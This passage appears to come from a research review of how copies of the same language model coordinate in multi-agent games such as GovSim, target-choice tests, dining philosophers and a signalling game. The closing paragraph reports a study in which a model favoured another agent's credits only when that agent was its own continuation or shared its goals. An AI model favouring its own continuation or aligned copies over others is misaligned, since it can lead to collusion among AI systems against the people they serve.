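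Neither Rehm nor Borah tested the universalization sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a good model for this test because it is recent and still overfishes. Giving some groups of its agents the full sentence and others only the limit would show whether the moral idea has any effect beyond that of the limit in a recent model.

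## When every player is a copy of the same model

In GovSim, all five agents in a group run on the same model, as do the agents in many practical systems. Identical agents, which share a model and have nearly the same prompt, cause problems for any method in which each player predicts the others.

Suppose two robots have to collect a red ball and a blue ball, and both get nothing if they reach for the same one. Both see red as the obvious choice. Each predicts that the other will take red, so each reaches for blue and they collide. Each has now seen the other reach for blue, so both predict blue and reach for red. They can repeat this indefinitely, even though each responds sensibly to its own prediction.

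When two copies of a model need to choose different actions, acting on a prediction makes it wrong. If an agent predicts that its partner will pick red, its best reply is blue, but a copy that reasons the same way also picks blue. When the robots need to lift one ball together, the best reply to red is red, so the copy also picks red and the prediction is correct. Two agents that always reason alike can therefore predict each other correctly only when they need to do the same thing.

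Two copies of the same model can still fail to coordinate. Language models usually sample their answers, so the copies don't always write the same text. If eight balls are equally good places to meet, one copy may expect its partner to choose red while the other expects green. Each goes to the ball it expects the other to choose, so they don't meet.

### The prediction method and its mathematical limit

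*Theory of Scene* calls this double failure the symmetry trap. Its researchers tested several prompts that have a model fill in a fixed series of fields before it acts. The plain prediction prompt has three main steps:

1. **Belief:** the agent compares its earlier predictions with what its partner did, and revises its view of the partner.
2. **Prediction:** the agent names the partner's next action.
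3. **Best response:** the agent chooses its own action in reply to the prediction.

SCoT uses the prediction and the best response. The belief step adds a simple form of the checking that Hypothetical Minds does with a program.

The researchers also calculated how often identical agents can avoid each other. If two agents with identical prompts choose at the same moment among eight targets, they draw independently from the same probability distribution, in which target *k* has probability *p*ₖ. They both choose target *k* with probability *p*ₖ², so their chance of colliding is Σ*p*ₖ², summed over the eight targets.

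This sum can't be less than 1/8. A sum of squares is never negative, so

0 ≤ Σ(*p*ₖ − 1/8)² = Σ*p*ₖ² − (2/8)Σ*p*ₖ + 8/64 = Σ*p*ₖ² − 1/8,

where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The agents therefore collide with probability at least 1/8 and choose different targets with probability at most 7/8. They reach that limit only by choosing uniformly at random.

Two agents need at least four steps to clear eight targets. To finish in four, they must avoid a collision every time, with eight, six, four and then two targets left. With *n* targets left, the limit is 1 − 1/*n*, so the chance of a perfect run is at most

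7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 35/128 ≈ 0.27.

No choice of model, shared prompt or temperature can exceed this limit. The limit doesn't apply when the agents are trying to meet, because two agents that always choose the first target on the list meet every time.

The figure of 0.27 applies only to a perfect run, and the test allowed ten steps. Two agents that chose at random among the remaining targets would fail only if they collided seven or more times. By the same step-by-step probabilities, they would finish in time in about 98% of runs. A pair of models that fails much more often does so because its agents choose the same targets too often, not because of the bound.

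### Splitting up and meeting

To succeed in the target-choice test, two agents had to clear all eight targets within ten steps without communicating. The targets were balls on a table, areas for drones to survey or places to search in a home. In the splitting version, a target counted as cleared only if exactly one agent chose it. In the meeting version, it counted only if both agents chose it in the same step. A mixed version had four targets of each kind.

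The main model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from 2026, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The prompt called one agent the Leader and the other the Follower, and told both that they "reason in exactly the same way". Each percentage in the table comes from 150 runs. In the ProAgent method, an agent infers the intention behind its partner's actions and chooses an action that complements that intention.

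| Prompt | Splitting | Meeting | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Plain prediction | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Hypothetical Minds | 66% | 62% | 47% |
| ProAgent | 69% | 72% | 35% |
| The researchers' own method | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting the partner's move helped the agents when they had to split up but hurt them when they had to meet. With the plain prediction prompt, forecasts of the partner's target were about 92% accurate in the meeting version. In the splitting version, accuracy was 34% on the first step and 31% afterwards, so seeing the partner's past choices didn't help. Predictions from Hypothetical Minds and ProAgent were also only about 30% accurate after the first step.

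Splitting could improve despite these poor forecasts because the agents only have to go to different targets, which they can do even when both forecasts are wrong. Wrong forecasts do more harm when the agents have to meet, since they needed eight successful steps out of ten.

In the meeting version, agents that made no predictions seem to have succeeded so often mostly because both tended to choose from the same end of the list. When the researchers showed one agent the targets in reverse order, these agents' success at meeting fell from 97% to 0%, and their success at splitting rose from 41% to 95%. Predicting the partner's choice did not make up for the loss of a shared order. With plain prediction, success at meeting fell from 87% to 1%.

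Another test is good evidence that the problem comes from both agents making predictions. In this test only one agent predicted, though both still ran on the same model. Averaged over the three versions, these pairs succeeded in 89% or 81% of runs, depending on which agent predicted, compared with 71% when both did and 65% when neither did. In the better arrangement, success at splitting reached 97%. The Leader and Follower labels may explain why it mattered which agent predicted.

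### Giving the agents a way to differ

In the researchers' own method, the agent assesses the shared situation instead of predicting its partners' moves. It first decides whether the work is already divided or everyone is working on the same targets. It then decides whether each target needs all the agents or only one. The prompt gives a rule for each case. All the agents take the first target that needs everyone, and they divide the single-agent targets in order, according to their labels.

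The method depends on those labels because better reasoning can't reliably separate two identical agents unless something distinguishes them. With identical descriptions and the temperature at zero, the agents split up in less than 1% of runs. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 93%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. When the task was to meet, they succeeded in every run, whatever their labels.

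This prompt also gives the agents much of the answer, as the universalization sentence does when it states a safe catch. To test whether the extra instructions explained the result, the researchers added them to the plain prediction prompt. Success at splitting rose from 73% to 89%, but success at meeting fell from 87% to 69%. The agents now had a common rule for choosing a target, but each still chose its move by responding to its own prediction. The instructions worked much better when the agents acted on them directly.

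In a second benchmark, *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of the same language model can do worse than chance when they act at the same time. The benchmark uses the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. Groups running on GPT-5.2 got stuck in 25% of runs and groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random.

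Two simple instructions that didn't involve forecasting each reduced Gemini's rate to zero in 20 runs. One was to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork. The other was for even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move also brought the rate to zero, but a single round left it at 87%.

Copies of a model also give similar answers when they have no reason to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. The table gives the chance that two copies of a model, or two people, gave the same answer.

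| Goal | Two copies of a model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Give the same answer as the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Give a different answer | 27% | 4% |

Copies agreed less often when the goal was to differ, so the models took the goal into account, but they didn't spread their answers widely enough. When the researchers had them list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so they could have differed more often. Part of the problem was that copies looking for an unusual answer often chose the same one.

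### Sharing the lake without talking

*Theory of Scene* also tested its prompts in GovSim, with 50 games in each of the three scenarios. The researchers removed the group chat and the universalization sentence. Each agent saw how much of the resource was left and what every agent had taken in earlier months.

In this study, "survival" is the average share of the twelve months that the resource lasted, not the share of runs that reached month twelve. Gains are group totals, with a sustainable maximum of 600 units, whereas the GovSim results given earlier were per agent, with a maximum of 120. The table gives both.

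| Prompt | Survival | Months | Group gain | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 26.5% | 3.2 | 155 | 31 |
| Plain prediction | 32.2% | 3.9 | 207 | 41 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 46.5% | 5.6 | 262 | 52 |
| ProAgent | 16.4% | 2.0 | 117 | 23 |
| The researchers' own method | 85.2% | 10.2 | 400 | 80 |

The researchers argue that in this game, an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Each agent keeps whatever it takes, and leaving fish in the lake doesn't help an agent that expects them to be gone next month. If all five copies think this way, they empty the lake and their forecast comes true. In the splitting game, by contrast, an agent's forecast led its copy to do something other than what the agent had predicted.

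This reasoning appeared in the first month of the pasture scenario, where agents using plain prediction or ProAgent expected the others to graze heavily and tried to pre-empt them. Agents that made no predictions made a different mistake. They worked out that the pasture would recover if they left half of it, but then each asked for the entire other half, which would have been safe for one shepherd but not for five. The universalization sentence corrects this mistake because it gives each agent its share of the limit.

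The researchers' explanation fits ProAgent better than it fits prediction in general. Plain prediction increased survival in the fishery from 5.6 months to 7.6 and changed it by less than a third of a month in the other two scenarios. Hypothetical Minds did better than no prediction in all three. Its agents mostly avoided both first-month mistakes and asked for less as the group grew. Predicting the other agents' moves therefore doesn't necessarily cause a race to harvest, though no prediction method kept the resource going for half the year on average across the three scenarios.

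Forecasting also became unwieldy in large groups. With 100 agents, Hypothetical Minds named an average of 92 of the other 99 in each prediction. In nearly half of its decisions, the agent fell back on a default move because its reply ran too long or the program couldn't read it.

In a longer version of GovSim, half of the pasture runs using the researchers' own method had collapsed by month 12. The agents usually divided the safe half of the pasture by five, but in the month a run collapsed they divided all of it by five, and that one mistake was enough to end the game.

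### Other models and mixed pairs

The researchers designed both the target-choice test and the method that did best on it. The test rewards the skill that their prompt describes, and its fixed list of targets makes it easy to follow a rule based on order. GovSim and the cooking game Overcooked are fairer tests because other researchers created them. In Overcooked, two identical agents delivered about 41% more dishes with plain prediction than without it, after an adjustment for difficulty, and 67% more with the researchers' own method. Prediction among copies can evidently help when a job has several stages and the agents can see what to do next.

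A bigger concern is that the main results come from one model. The researchers repeated the target-choice test on three other models, but they did not repeat GovSim. The table shows success without prediction and then with plain prediction.

| Model running both agents | Splitting | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (main model) | 41% → 73% | 97% → 87% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49% → 67% | 100% → 100% |
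| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% → 87% | 83% → 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45% → 60% | 71% → 71% |

Only the main model was clearly worse at meeting when it made predictions. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, getting better at meeting and perhaps slightly worse at splitting up. It already split up well without predictions, so they could improve little there. These results are consistent with the argument about identical agents, but they show that the effect of a prediction prompt depends on how a model chooses without one. The researchers' method averaged at least 98% on all four models.

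If using identical models causes the problem, pairing different models should help. The researchers paired an agent running the main Qwen model with one running Gemma. With plain prediction, this mixed pair succeeded in 84% of runs on average across the three versions, compared with 71% for two copies of Qwen and 78% for two copies of Gemma. The gain wasn't simply due to Gemma being the better player, since the mixed pair also beat two copies of Gemma.

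Pairing the main model with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B lowered the overall average to 66%. But the pair succeeded at splitting 81% of the time, more than either model did with a copy of itself (73% and 60%), although the difference from 73% could be due to chance. A different partner appears to help with splitting even when it is weaker, but its mistakes can do more harm elsewhere.

Prompts can also make agents running on the same model differ. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave agents in a guessing game distinct personas and asked them to think about what the others might do. Groups running on GPT-4.1, Gemini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model then acted as a coordinated whole, according to Riedl's statistical measures. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model largely failed to do so, and a Qwen model tended to freeze when it was unclear how to coordinate.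 For the larger models, thinking about the others was at least compatible with good coordination when each agent had its own persona.

### Telling an agent that its partner is a copy

An agent that knows its partner is a copy might use that information to work out what the partner will do. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models their partners were copies had an average effect, across all 16 models, too small to distinguish from chance, although models without built-in reasoning got better at giving different answers.

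The same information made things worse in another game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had two agents play Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no points lost either way. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and collect 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and collect half a point.

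The light would be a perfect signal if the players had agreed on its meaning, but they haven't, so "on" could stand for either animal. The researchers therefore treat removing the wall as the best choice. Bob then guesses correctly and the pair keeps 5 points.

As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that Bob was an identical instance of the same model. Otherwise it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. It behaved as if a copy would understand the signal, but Bob could not tell from the light which animal Alice had seen, because she would have turned it on for either one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall more than 95% of the time when the prompt did not describe Bob as a copy. When it did, they removed the wall only about half the time if they saw a dog.

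A signal can work between copies if the model always uses it the same way. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to signal a cat, even when the prompt didn't describe its partner as a copy, and it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 lacked a fixed habit that its copy could rely on.

Newer models don't reliably solve the original game, in which the prompt doesn't describe the partner as a copy. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 6% of the time at low effort and 11% at high effort, well below the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist.

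Repetition makes the problem much easier. Hayler and colleagues also tested a ten-round version with levers instead of the animals and shapes instead of the light. The maximum score was 100 points, and revealing the answer every round would earn 50. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83, and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96. The agents could see how their partner had interpreted the first few signals and keep using whatever had worked.

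The researchers then wrote a short instruction that rules out acting on an arbitrary convention. With it, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time in the one-round game, whichever of the four played Bob. But in the ten-round game, the same instruction reduced the averages to 50, because the agents kept revealing the answer and never built a convention.

*Theory of Scene* also tested this instruction. Agents given it succeeded 57% of the time at splitting and 67% at meeting, because any way of dividing equal targets is arbitrary and the agents kept rejecting their options. In GovSim, where an equal share is an obvious choice, agents following the instruction survived for 59% of the year without predicting anyone's moves, longer than with any of the three prediction methods.

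Knowing that a partner is a copy could also support cooperation. Universalization favours cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it compares only the outcomes in which both players act alike. If a player is certain that its copy will choose as it does, those are the only possible outcomes. The usual prediction prompt doesn't lead the agent to this reasoning, because it has the agent first forecast the partner's move and then treat it as fixed when choosing its own.

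*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of cooperation by offering it different ways to divide credits between itself and another agent. The model gave weight to the other agent's credits only when that agent was its own continuation or had similar goals. With its continuation, it acted as if it wanted the largest combined total, even when one of the two lost out. The researchers attribute this to concern for the other agent's outcome. They found no sign that the model cooperated with copies because it could predict what they would do.
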